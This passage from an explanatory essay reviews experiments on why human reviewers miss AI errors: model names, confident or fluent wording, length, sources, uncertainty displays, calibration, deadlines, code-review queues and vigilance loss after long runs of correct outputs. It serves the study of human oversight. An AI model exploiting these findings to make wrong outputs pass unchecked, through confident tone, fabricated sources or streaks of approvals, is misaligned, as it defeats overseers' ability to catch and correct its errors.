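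A more specialised label may not increase trust in AI either. Landrum (2026) found that people generally saw AI health advice as competent but still considered licensed clinicians more credible. According to PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI*, people trusted a source labelled "AI nurse" no more than one labelled ChatGPT.

### Teachers correcting wrong marks

In most of these experiments, people rated texts or chose between them, whereas an overseer has to notice an error and correct it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this more directly with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. Some were told that a colleague had proposed the mark, and others that an AI system had.

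About half of the teachers saw a mark that was too harsh, because the student deserved 8, and the rest saw one that was too lenient, because the student deserved 2. The teachers had a list showing which answers were correct, so they could work out the fair mark without knowing much about the subject. They then entered their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

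| Proposed mark | Average distance from the fair mark, colleague's label | Average distance, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected harsh marks less fully when they believed an AI had given the marks. The paper reports that the remaining error was 22% larger after statistical adjustment and about 14% larger in the plain averages. For lenient marks, the difference was small and in the opposite direction, and could easily be due to chance.

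These teachers were somewhat reluctant to let AI mark students' work, averaging about −1 on a scale from −5 to 5. The AI label still made them less likely to correct some errors, so an overseer's general scepticism about AI does not guarantee that they will catch its mistakes. The effect also appeared among teachers who reported high technological literacy, though the differences between groups of teachers were uncertain.

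It isn't clear why the direction of the error mattered. Goulas and colleagues suggest that a strict mark makes an AI grader seem more competent, and in their analysis perceived ability accounts for most of the effect. But they also report that teachers considered the AI less able than a colleague in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Teachers rated ability after choosing their marks, so they may partly have been justifying those marks.

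The experiment had no time limit, and the fair mark was unusually easy to find. Even so, the teachers' marks missed it by more than a point on average under every label. Goulas and colleagues say that time pressure and fatigue could make people rely more on either the AI or their own judgment, and leave the question to future research.

### Famous authors in peer review

The best-tested parallel to a famous model's name is a famous scientist's name on a paper. Peer reviewers are experts, but they can seldom verify a paper completely, and they often fit reviewing around other duties. Many journals and conferences use single-blind review, in which reviewers see the authors' names. Double-blind review hides those names from reviewers, like blind review of AI output.

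At a computer science conference in 2017, Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin assigned each submission to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. The odds of recommending a paper by a famous author were about 1.6 times as high among reviewers who saw the names. The multiplier was similar for papers from top universities and about 2.1 for papers from top companies. A multiplier of 1.6 would raise a 25% chance of a favourable recommendation to about 35%.

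Jürgen Huber and colleagues (2022) invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the same finance paper, written by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and a little-known younger colleague. Reviewers saw only Smith's name, only the colleague's name, or no name. With no name shown, 48% of reviewers recommended rejection. Smith's name lowered that share to 23%, and the colleague's name raised it to 65%.

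An author's record may be fair evidence of things a reviewer can't see, such as how carefully the author checked the data. But the reviewers in Huber's experiment all had the same full paper, and it's hard to believe that a name should change the rejection rate by 42 percentage points. Neither experiment had an agreed correct verdict, so they show that names change decisions but not how many more errors get through.

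Peer review is also only partly comparable to AI review. Peer reviewers usually have weeks instead of minutes, and a scientist's fame rests on a career, while a new model can inherit its name from a predecessor that worked quite differently. But in both cases, names can influence reviewers even when they have expertise and access to the full work.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

There seems to be no published experiment that directly tests how a model's name affects people's review of AI output under time pressure. Such an experiment would give people identical wrong outputs, some under a famous model's name and others under an unknown model's, with too little time to check them fully. It would then compare how many wrong outputs people accepted under each name. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports that LLM judges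 changed their scores when researchers swapped the labels ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on outputs. Morabito and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the reputations of specific models, because they never measured what participants already thought of each one.

A good test would include both correct and incorrect outputs, to distinguish whether a famous name makes people more lenient, accepting perhaps 10 percentage points more of both, or more accurate, accepting more of only the correct ones. The test would also need a group with plenty of time, to show whether the deadline changes the effect of the name.

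Suppose that reviewers with plenty of time accept 30% of an unknown model's wrong outputs and 40% of a famous model's. If a deadline raised these rates to 50% and 60%, reviewers would miss more errors, but the name would still add only 10 points. If the deadline instead left the unknown model's rate at 30% and raised the famous model's to 60%, hurried reviewers would be using the name in place of checking. We can't tell from the existing experiments which of these is closer to the truth. A deadline could even weaken the effect of a name, if hurried reviewers rejected whatever they had no time to read.

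## How fluency, confidence and length change judgments

Blind review hides a model's name but not its prose, so people may still judge an answer by how easily it reads, how confident it sounds or how long it is. The effects of these cues are harder to test than the effect of a name. A researcher can swap two names without changing the text, but a model told to sound more confident may also make different claims. If readers then judge the answer differently, the cause could be the tone or the claims.

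### When a preference for style is a bias

If a model's confident answers are right more often than its hesitant ones, readers have good reason to trust them more. To test whether confidence itself sways people, researchers have to write the same claims in a confident version and a hesitant one, and show the versions to different people. As with names, they should do this with both right and wrong answers, so they can tell whether people are judging more leniently or more accurately.

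Even a careful experiment that breaks the link between confidence and accuracy can't show whether trusting confident text is a mistake in ordinary use. A reader with that habit will do badly in the experiment even if the habit works well there. To judge the habit, researchers would need to separately measure how often confident answers are right in unedited outputs.

### Ease of reading

People tend to treat *processing fluency*, the ease with which they take in information, as a sign of truth. In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Repeated statements became more believable, while new ones didn't. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easy-to-read statements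 true slightly more often. Repetition might be weak evidence of truth in ordinary life, but the colour of the text has no bearing on whether a statement is true.

Experiments with newer media have been harder to interpret. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) reports that reducing a video's visual clarity made it harder to process and lowered its credibility rating from 6.2 to 5.8 on a 7-point scale. However, 126 of the 171 people who saw the less clear version thought it had been digitally altered, compared with 22 of the 162 who saw the original. Suspicion that the video had been altered could explain the lower rating just as well as the difficulty of processing it.

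AI text is usually more fluent than human text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), readers found the AI's text easier to read in about 70% of pairs. If a model writes its wrong answers as smoothly as its right ones, readers can't use fluency to tell them apart. In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), 81 participants rated fluent fabrications about as highly as true text (6.28 and 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance). To show that fluency was the reason, the study would also need to test clumsy versions of the same fabrications.

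### Confident wording

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), the best-known test of confident wording, used five language models that are now long out of date. The models summarised news, described products and answered how-to questions, with hidden instructions to sound either cautious and unfamiliar with the topic or authoritative and knowledgeable. Paid annotators, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked factual errors in the outputs. The researchers checked a sample more carefully themselves.

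| Style requested | Outputs with factual errors, according to annotators | Outputs with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The annotators reported the most errors in the cautious outputs, where the researchers found the fewest. In the authoritative outputs, the researchers found errors about eleven times as often as the annotators did. Confidence was therefore a misleading cue in these outputs, and the annotators seem to have followed it.

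The outputs also differed in content, however. The cautious ones tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. Comparing the annotators' ratings with the researchers' within each style partly addresses this, but errors in the authoritative outputs may also have been harder to find. The careful ratings covered only about 60 outputs per style and came from the researchers who designed the study.

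The annotators also had little reason to check thoroughly. They earned £0.60 per pair of outputs, and median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error.

Hosking and colleagues tested complex language in the same way, and it had much less effect. Annotators reported factual errors in 5.1% of the simply worded outputs and 4.4% of the complex ones. The researchers found errors in 25.0% of the simple outputs and 18.6% of the complex ones, so complex wording may have been a slight sign of accuracy that the annotators didn't use.

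*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) came closer to holding the content fixed. Each of 800 people read one AI explanation of a moral judgment about a pictured scene. The researchers had planted an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail in many of the explanations. They then made versions that differed only in the words that express certainty, such as "might" or "definitely".

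Readers reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. These averages appear to include explanations with no planted error, so part of the drop may be due to fewer false alarms. The wording did not detectably change how much people trusted the system or agreed with its verdict, so a survey of trust alone would have missed the effect.

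The fall from neutral to confident wording was 6.5 percentage points, modest compared with the gaps in Hosking's results. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but tone may have caused only part of those gaps.

The effect of confident wording was clearest for omissions, which were already the hardest errors to notice. Across all wordings, readers flagged 39.4% of the explanations with an omission and 69.0% of those with a contradiction. Omissions were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined model explanations with no planted errors. A code reviewer faces the same difficulty when a tidy description leaves out a risk. But moral judgments often have no agreed answer, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for code.

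Rewriting can also make a carefully worded text sound more confident. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) reports that when AI systems repeatedly passed on a hedged text about artificial sweeteners, the language became more assertive and readers found it more credible, even though the rewriting added no new evidence. Readers' intentions to act on the text did not rise to match.

### Length

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied both length and stated certainty in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, published in a journal in 2025. In the main experiment, 179 people each saw a model's answers to 40 exam or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The answer to a question stayed the same, but the response described the model as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" and included a long explanation, a short one or none. For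 GPT-3.5, the median response was 115 words with a long explanation, 34 with a short one and 9 with none.

People rated answers as more likely to be right when the model said it was surer, and also when it wrote more. Longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by how often a person rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the data favoured no real difference by about 4 to 1.

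Longer explanations contain more reasons as well as more words, so the experiment can't show which of the two persuaded people. The participants also knew little about the questions. On the exam questions where they could see GPT-3.5's answers, they scored 51%, and the model scored 52%. Experts could get more from a long explanation because they can recognise bad reasons.

Explanations don't always raise confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's average confidence in their own decisions stayed between 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7 whether or not they saw an explanation. They were about a quarter of a point more confident when the AI was highly certain than when it wasn't. Steyvers and colleagues instead asked people about the model's accuracy, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results.

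### Explanations and sources

The studies of length and wording mostly measured estimates and error reports, but *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured whether people accepted the AI's answer. In the study, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Each of Theta's answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

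| Shown with the answer | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The last column shows the rate of overreliance. It was high partly because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already believed.

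Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 44.5% to 47.7%, because agreement with right answers rose more. Explanations might therefore help an ordinary user of a mostly correct model, but an overseer whose job is to catch rare errors would miss more of them.

Sources were more useful because they increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. This happened even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When sources were available, people opened at least one about 26% of the time. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Some of that gap may exist because careful people are more likely to open links. People spent about two minutes on a question when they opened a source and one minute when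 they didn't.

Readers can use a list of sources to check an answer, or take it as a sign that the answer is credible. Participants wrote that answers with sources seemed more credible, and they were more confident when a wrong answer had sources but no explanation (5.43 out of 7) than when it had neither (4.92). Theta's sources were real, relevant and generally accurate. Fabricated sources might make an answer look just as credible to people who never open them, without helping anyone check it.

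Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations had contradictions, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. The difference suggests that at least some people were reading the content, but Kim and colleagues didn't assign the contradictions at random, and the three questions may have been easier for other reasons.

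### Marking the uncertain parts

If confident wording makes people check less, marking the doubtful parts of an answer might make them check more. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people who had degrees but no medical jobs. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with the help of AI answers, half of which were wrong. Everyone saw the same text, but the uncertainty markings differed between four groups:

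- no marking
- one bar for the whole answer
- a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning
- coloured highlights on individual words.

The researchers also logged whether people opened the links in the answer or searched the web.

Highlighting uncertain words increased agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, and the effect did not detectably differ between right and wrong answers. Perhaps people assumed the unmarked words were safe to trust. The other two displays did not detectably change agreement.

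However, the diagram of reasoning steps did reduce checking. The estimated rate of opening links fell from 0.56 to 0.32 per question, and the rate of searching the web fell from 0.34 to 0.25, even though participants who saw the diagram were less confident in their own answers. One of them wrote that they hadn't checked because the tool seemed to summarise all the key information.

Final accuracy was similar in all four groups, at 62% to 66%, and so was the time people took. People who saw the diagram checked less, without a detectable loss of accuracy or gain in speed. Each display also had its own visual design, and the methods for calculating uncertainty varied, so something other than the level of detail may have changed people's behaviour.

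### Whether stated confidence is becoming a better cue

Confidence would be a better cue if models expressed it more accurately. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, asking each model for an answer and the probability that it was right. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. Guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence each time gives 0.1875 on average.

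Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103 (lower is better). One human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models weren't always better than older ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, behind Google's previous generation. Because Gemini 3.1 models were at both ends of the ranking, a reader who knew only the family name couldn't tell how far to trust a stated 90%. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

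Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, found that five older models overestimated their accuracy on reasoning problems by 20 to 60 percentage points. The models' average confidence was similar even though their accuracy varied widely, so confidence was little use for choosing between them.

Within one model, though, small differences in stated confidence were very informative. For GPT-4o and o1, a 10-point drop in confidence went with a drop of about 25 points in accuracy, so a reader who saw "90% sure" should have been much more worried than a 10% chance of error would warrant.

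The same study tested how seeing these numbers affects people. Showing participants a model's answer raised their accuracy by roughly 6 to 7 points, and adding the model's stated confidence brought no significant further gain. Adding it did make them more overconfident: their overconfidence grew by 7.6 points when they saw both the answer and the confidence, compared with 4.2 points when they saw only the answer.

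Training can improve a model's calibration. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training that made a model uncertain about its wrong answers, where it had been confident before, without making its reasoning less accurate. However, Ahuja's weak results for summaries of real financial filings suggest that better calibration on test questions may not carry over to real work.

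Most tests of calibration ask the model for a number, while overseers usually see ordinary prose. Steyvers and colleagues calculated how well models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, and the scores were about 0.75 to 0.78, where guessing gives 0.5. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.6, because the explanations didn't include useful warnings that were present in the internal probabilities.

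The researchers then reanalysed their data, keeping only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the exam questions didn't improve, because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a correct one. An overseer who can block an output or send it to a second reader can benefit from a warning in the wording without knowing the correct answer.

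## What time limits do to checking

In most of the experiments on names and style, people could take as long as they liked, so the results can't show whether a deadline makes people check less. To test that, researchers have to keep the task and the advice the same and change only the time available.

### Puzzles with and without a timer

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), people prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens. Each puzzle gave the alien's symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines, so a careful person could work out the best medicine from the information on screen. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. A second-best medicine treated fewer symptoms and earned half a mark.

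Some participants saw the recommendation together with the puzzle. Others had to answer first and could revise after seeing the recommendation. In the time-pressure condition, a timer counted down from 60 seconds on each puzzle. At zero, it turned red and kept counting, but participants could still answer.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, alternating between having a timer and not having one. The researchers expected the timer to increase overreliance among people who saw the recommendation with the puzzle. Overreliance here means giving the same answer as the AI when that answer was wrong or second-best. Their overreliance rose only from 51% to 56%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.13).

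The design probably hid part of the effect. People who started without a timer sped up once they had one and kept up the faster pace after the timer was removed, so many people in the untimed shifts had already learned to hurry. In the second experiment, each of 316 people therefore worked a single 20-minute shift, either with or without a timer.

| AI recommendation | Timer | Accuracy (0–1) | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
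|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| None | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Shown with the puzzle | No | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Shown with the puzzle | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Shown after a first answer | No | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Shown after a first answer | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

This time the timer increased overreliance on recommendations shown with the puzzle (p = 0.008). People also worked almost twice as fast, and their accuracy fell by only 0.03.

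### Why accuracy barely moved

About 40 in every 100 recommendations were wrong or second-best, so an 18-point rise in overreliance means that people copied about 7 more of these per 100 puzzles. Many of the 7 were second-best medicines, which still earned half a mark, and some people would have got the puzzle wrong anyway. Following the AI more readily would also have helped on the 60 puzzles where it was right.

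So the accuracy score depends on both how good the AI is and how well people check it. It also doesn't measure how much work people get through. At 41 seconds per puzzle, a person finishes about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes, compared with 16 at 76 seconds. Going by the averages, the hurried person earns about 22 marks instead of 12, but copies about 7 bad recommendations instead of 3. The extra marks justify the extra errors in a puzzle game, but the same tradeoff could be very harmful in a hospital.

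Hurried people still did better with the AI than without it. Accuracy without the AI fell from 0.66 to 0.51 under time pressure, so the advice seems to have prevented most of that drop.

People also differed in how much they overrelied on the advice. Even with a timer, the half of participants who overrelied less scored higher than the AI would have scored alone, while the other half didn't. Overreliance was fairly stable, since a person's level in the first ten minutes predicted their level in the last ten.

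### Pathologists with ten seconds

The puzzle-solvers were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology professionals, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit.

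The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA testing. In 38 of the 560 judgments made with the AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right without the AI became wrong after seeing its wrong estimate. In 29 others, an expert corrected a mistake after seeing a correct AI estimate. The AI still reduced the average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

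The 7% figure understates how often experts gave in to wrong advice, because the 560 judgments include all the cases where the AI was right. But some experts might have changed their minds after two weeks even without advice. No group repeated the task without the AI, so we can't tell how many.

These reversals were equally common with and without a time limit, at 19 of 280 judgments in each condition. But the reversed estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. This is weak evidence that time pressure makes the errors larger, because each condition had only 19 cases and Rosbach and colleagues didn't test the difference statistically.

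They also measured how strongly the AI's estimate pulled the experts' estimates towards it. The standard measure is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30%. The pathologist has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the advice, so the weight is 0.5. Staying at 20% would give a weight of 0, and adopting the AI's 40% would give 1.

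Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always stays between 0 and 1. It divides the distance the person moved by the sum of that distance and the remaining distance to the advice. In the example, this is 10/(10 + 10), which is also 0.5. But it ignores direction, so a pathologist who moved from 20% down to 10%, away from the advice, would still get 10/(10 + 30), or 0.25.

The average weight was 0.48 without the time limit and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). For the pathologist in the example, this raises the final estimate from 29.6% to 30.8%, so the increase was small for a typical judgment. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) reported a similar increase among the reversed judgments, from 0.58 to 0.65, in an earlier paper on the same experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*.

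Giving advice more weight can be the right choice. If the true figure in the example is 40%, the pathologist should have moved further. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that a weight of about 0.5 is generally sensible when the advice is independent and well-intentioned, while people typically give it about 0.3. The experts also made less accurate estimates of their own when rushed, which is a good reason to rely on the AI a little more.

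### When pressure weakens the advice

Time pressure can also make people follow an AI less. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) separated the time people had to look at a problem from the time they had to make a final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. People followed the AI more when they had longer to make the final decision. The effect of more time to look at the problem depended on the task.

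The likely reason is that using advice also takes time. Someone with a few seconds left has to read the suggestion, compare it with their own answer and decide whether to switch, so keeping the first answer is quicker. But if the advice appears before the person has an answer, accepting it is quickest.

The alien puzzle results fit this. The timer increased overreliance by 18 points when the recommendation came with the puzzle, but by 8 points when people had to answer before seeing it. This is one reason some designers ask people to make their own judgment before showing them the advice.

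The effect of a deadline also depends on which part of the work it cuts short. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. When an automated aid gave its advice before the inspection, the shorter limit harmed performance both for people who had the aid and for those who didn't. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter limit harmed only those without the aid. Perhaps people who had too little time to inspect the X-rays themselves were more willing to use advice that came later.

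Rosbach and colleagues cite this study as evidence that time pressure can reduce reliance, but its main reported results concern performance and support that claim only indirectly. If hurried people had followed a highly reliable aid more often, their performance should not have fallen in either experiment. In most cases, people using the aid did worse than the aid would have done alone.

Relying more on an aid under time pressure can improve performance. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 study by Stephen Rice and David Keller in which people with plenty of time often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than it. Under time pressure, they tended to comply with the aid and did as well as it or better. The same compliance would have hurt their performance if the aid had been unreliable.

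People may also have good reason to doubt their own judgment when rushed. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* cites an experiment in which people matched faces with nearly 90% accuracy when they saw them for two seconds, but only about 60% when they saw them for a fifth of a second. With so little time, even a mediocre aid could be more accurate than the person using it.

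None of this shows directly that people check less, because someone could examine the content carefully and then agree with the AI. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) measured checking more directly. People had to uncover parts of each X-ray with a mouse, so the researchers could record how much of the image each person had seen before deciding. In a later visual search experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey (2022) found that people searched less under time pressure and also when they had an aid, whose advice they followed without checking thoroughly.

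### Rushing with time to spare

A deadline can change people's behaviour even when it leaves them enough time. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong half the time, and could then change their answer. They normally earned a 50-cent bonus for each correct answer and took about 30 seconds. When the bonus also required answering within 30 seconds, they took about 20.

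Some participants also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT. In this group, the timer made people less likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong. It also made them less likely to correct a wrong answer when the AI was right, although the paper's fuller statistical models didn't show a clear effect of pressure on these corrections. Time pressure may have made people worse at telling good advice from bad. If it had only made them follow the AI more often, they would have corrected more of their mistakes.

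The researchers also threatened to deduct 80 cents for each wrong answer. Participants then spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. People can identify fake reviews only about 55% of the time without help, so the participants probably had no good way to use the extra time. In the earlier formula for when to check, d was low however long they looked.

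### What people do with more time

Extra time may also do little if people start by asking an AI. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) had 393 people play city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to settle a dispute over polluted water. Participants had seven documents of varying trustworthiness and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay explaining their decision. Some could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and assessments of their trustworthiness, and lost points for mistakes such as fabrications.

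| Access to the chatbot | Average score with 10 minutes | Average score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did better than those who got it near the end. With 30 minutes the order reversed, though those differences could be chance. A clearer result is that the extra 20 minutes added three to four points for people who started alone, but only about one point for people who started with the chatbot.

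People who had the chatbot throughout the 30 minutes were also worse at judging the sources, rating the trustworthiness of 34% of the documents correctly, compared with 44% for people without a chatbot. A longer deadline therefore doesn't guarantee that people will use the time to check. But the chatbot described the documents accurately in the researchers' tests, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have caught its errors.

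### A queue instead of a countdown

Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure in a clinic usually comes from the number of cases, not from a countdown on each one. The same is true of code review.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, and the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

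The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

| For every 100 pull requests before the target | Before | April 2026 (approximate) |
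|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month before and after. Most of the extra work went into approvals without comment, which roughly doubled for the median reviewer. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review and dealt with the rest more quickly.

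The figures can't prove this. A reviewer may read a good change carefully and have no comments. The company also introduced AI reviewers and began to approve some changes automatically, so part of the fall in human review was deliberate. By the end of the study, 84% of pull requests received an automated AI review. AI-written changes were also about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month, and they took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging.

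Public code shows a similar but less certain pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of about 33,600 pull requests written by AI agents in popular projects had no recorded review, though maintainers may have read some without leaving a trace. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people working on public projects run by AI developers and similar organisations usually reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the data were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may have caused it.

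Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* suggest that a growing volume of changes may lead teams to adopt AI for review. But the study's results don't support the idea that doing so solves the problem.

### Whether reverts reveal missed errors

If hurried reviewers at the company had missed many more bugs, developers might have had to undo more merged changes with *reverts*, which are pull requests that remove an earlier change. He et al. found that the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Developers who submitted AI-written changes also weren't unusually likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within the next two weeks.

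A steady revert rate is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it could hide a smaller decline. A bug leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. Suppose 5% of merged changes contain a bug and developers revert 40% of those, which gives a revert rate of 2%. If the share with a bug rises to 8% but developers revert only 25% of them, the revert rate is still 2%. This could happen if AI makes it easier to write a repair than to undo a change that other code already depends on.

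Other figures from the company are less reassuring. He and colleagues estimate that, as AI use increased, reverts per developer grew to 1.4 times their earlier level and all pull requests to 1.8 times, so the number of reverts rose even though their share didn't. Bug fixes grew faster than pull requests as a whole, to 2.6 times their earlier level. The researchers had no records linking the fixes to the original bugs, so they can't say whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones.

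Reverts are also a poor measure of slower damage, such as code that works but is hard to maintain or a security flaw that nobody has found yet. Finding out whether lighter review let more errors through would require thoroughly checking random samples of the changes merged before and after the target.

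## How a record of reliability leads reviewers to stop looking

Reviewers can check less even without a deadline or a long queue, because everything they have checked so far was fine. When a model is usually right, they have good evidence that the next output will be right too. But they also get used to approving outputs and get little practice at finding mistakes.

### From correct outputs to missed errors

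A run of correct outputs lowers the reviewer's expectation of error. Suppose a reviewer starts by treating every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After they check n outputs and find no errors, the probability that the next one is wrong is 1/(n + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. That is about 8% after ten correct outputs and 2% after fifty. In the earlier example, a five-minute check was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 6%, so this reviewer should stop checking after 15 correct outputs in a row.

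Reviewers don't do this calculation while reviewing code, but it shows that expecting fewer errors isn't a mistake in itself. It is a mistake if the reviewer counts outputs they approved without checking, since they wouldn't have noticed errors in those. It is also a mistake if the next output is of a different kind. For example, a reviewer who has seen fifty harmless commands that list files has little evidence about whether a command that deletes files is safe.

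Habit is harder to correct because it doesn't depend on what the reviewer believes. Someone who has clicked "approve" forty times may click again before reading the request, even if they would have recognised the danger if they had read it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it.

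Even people trying to look carefully miss more errors when errors are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did. One explanation is that people who rarely find anything learn to give up sooner.

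Another possible reason people miss more targets when targets are rare is that they respond too fast. In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that letting people take back their last response eliminated most of the extra misses in a simple search task. Later experiments by Wolfe's group found that people still missed many rare targets in harder images, so haste can't be the whole explanation. An overseer who approves an agent's command usually can't take back the approval.

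A more reliable model can leave fewer undetected errors even if its overseers get much worse at catching them. In 1,000 images at Wolfe's higher rate, people would miss 35 of 500 tools, while at the lower rate they would miss 3 of 10. The drop in detection is most worrying when the rare errors are very harmful.

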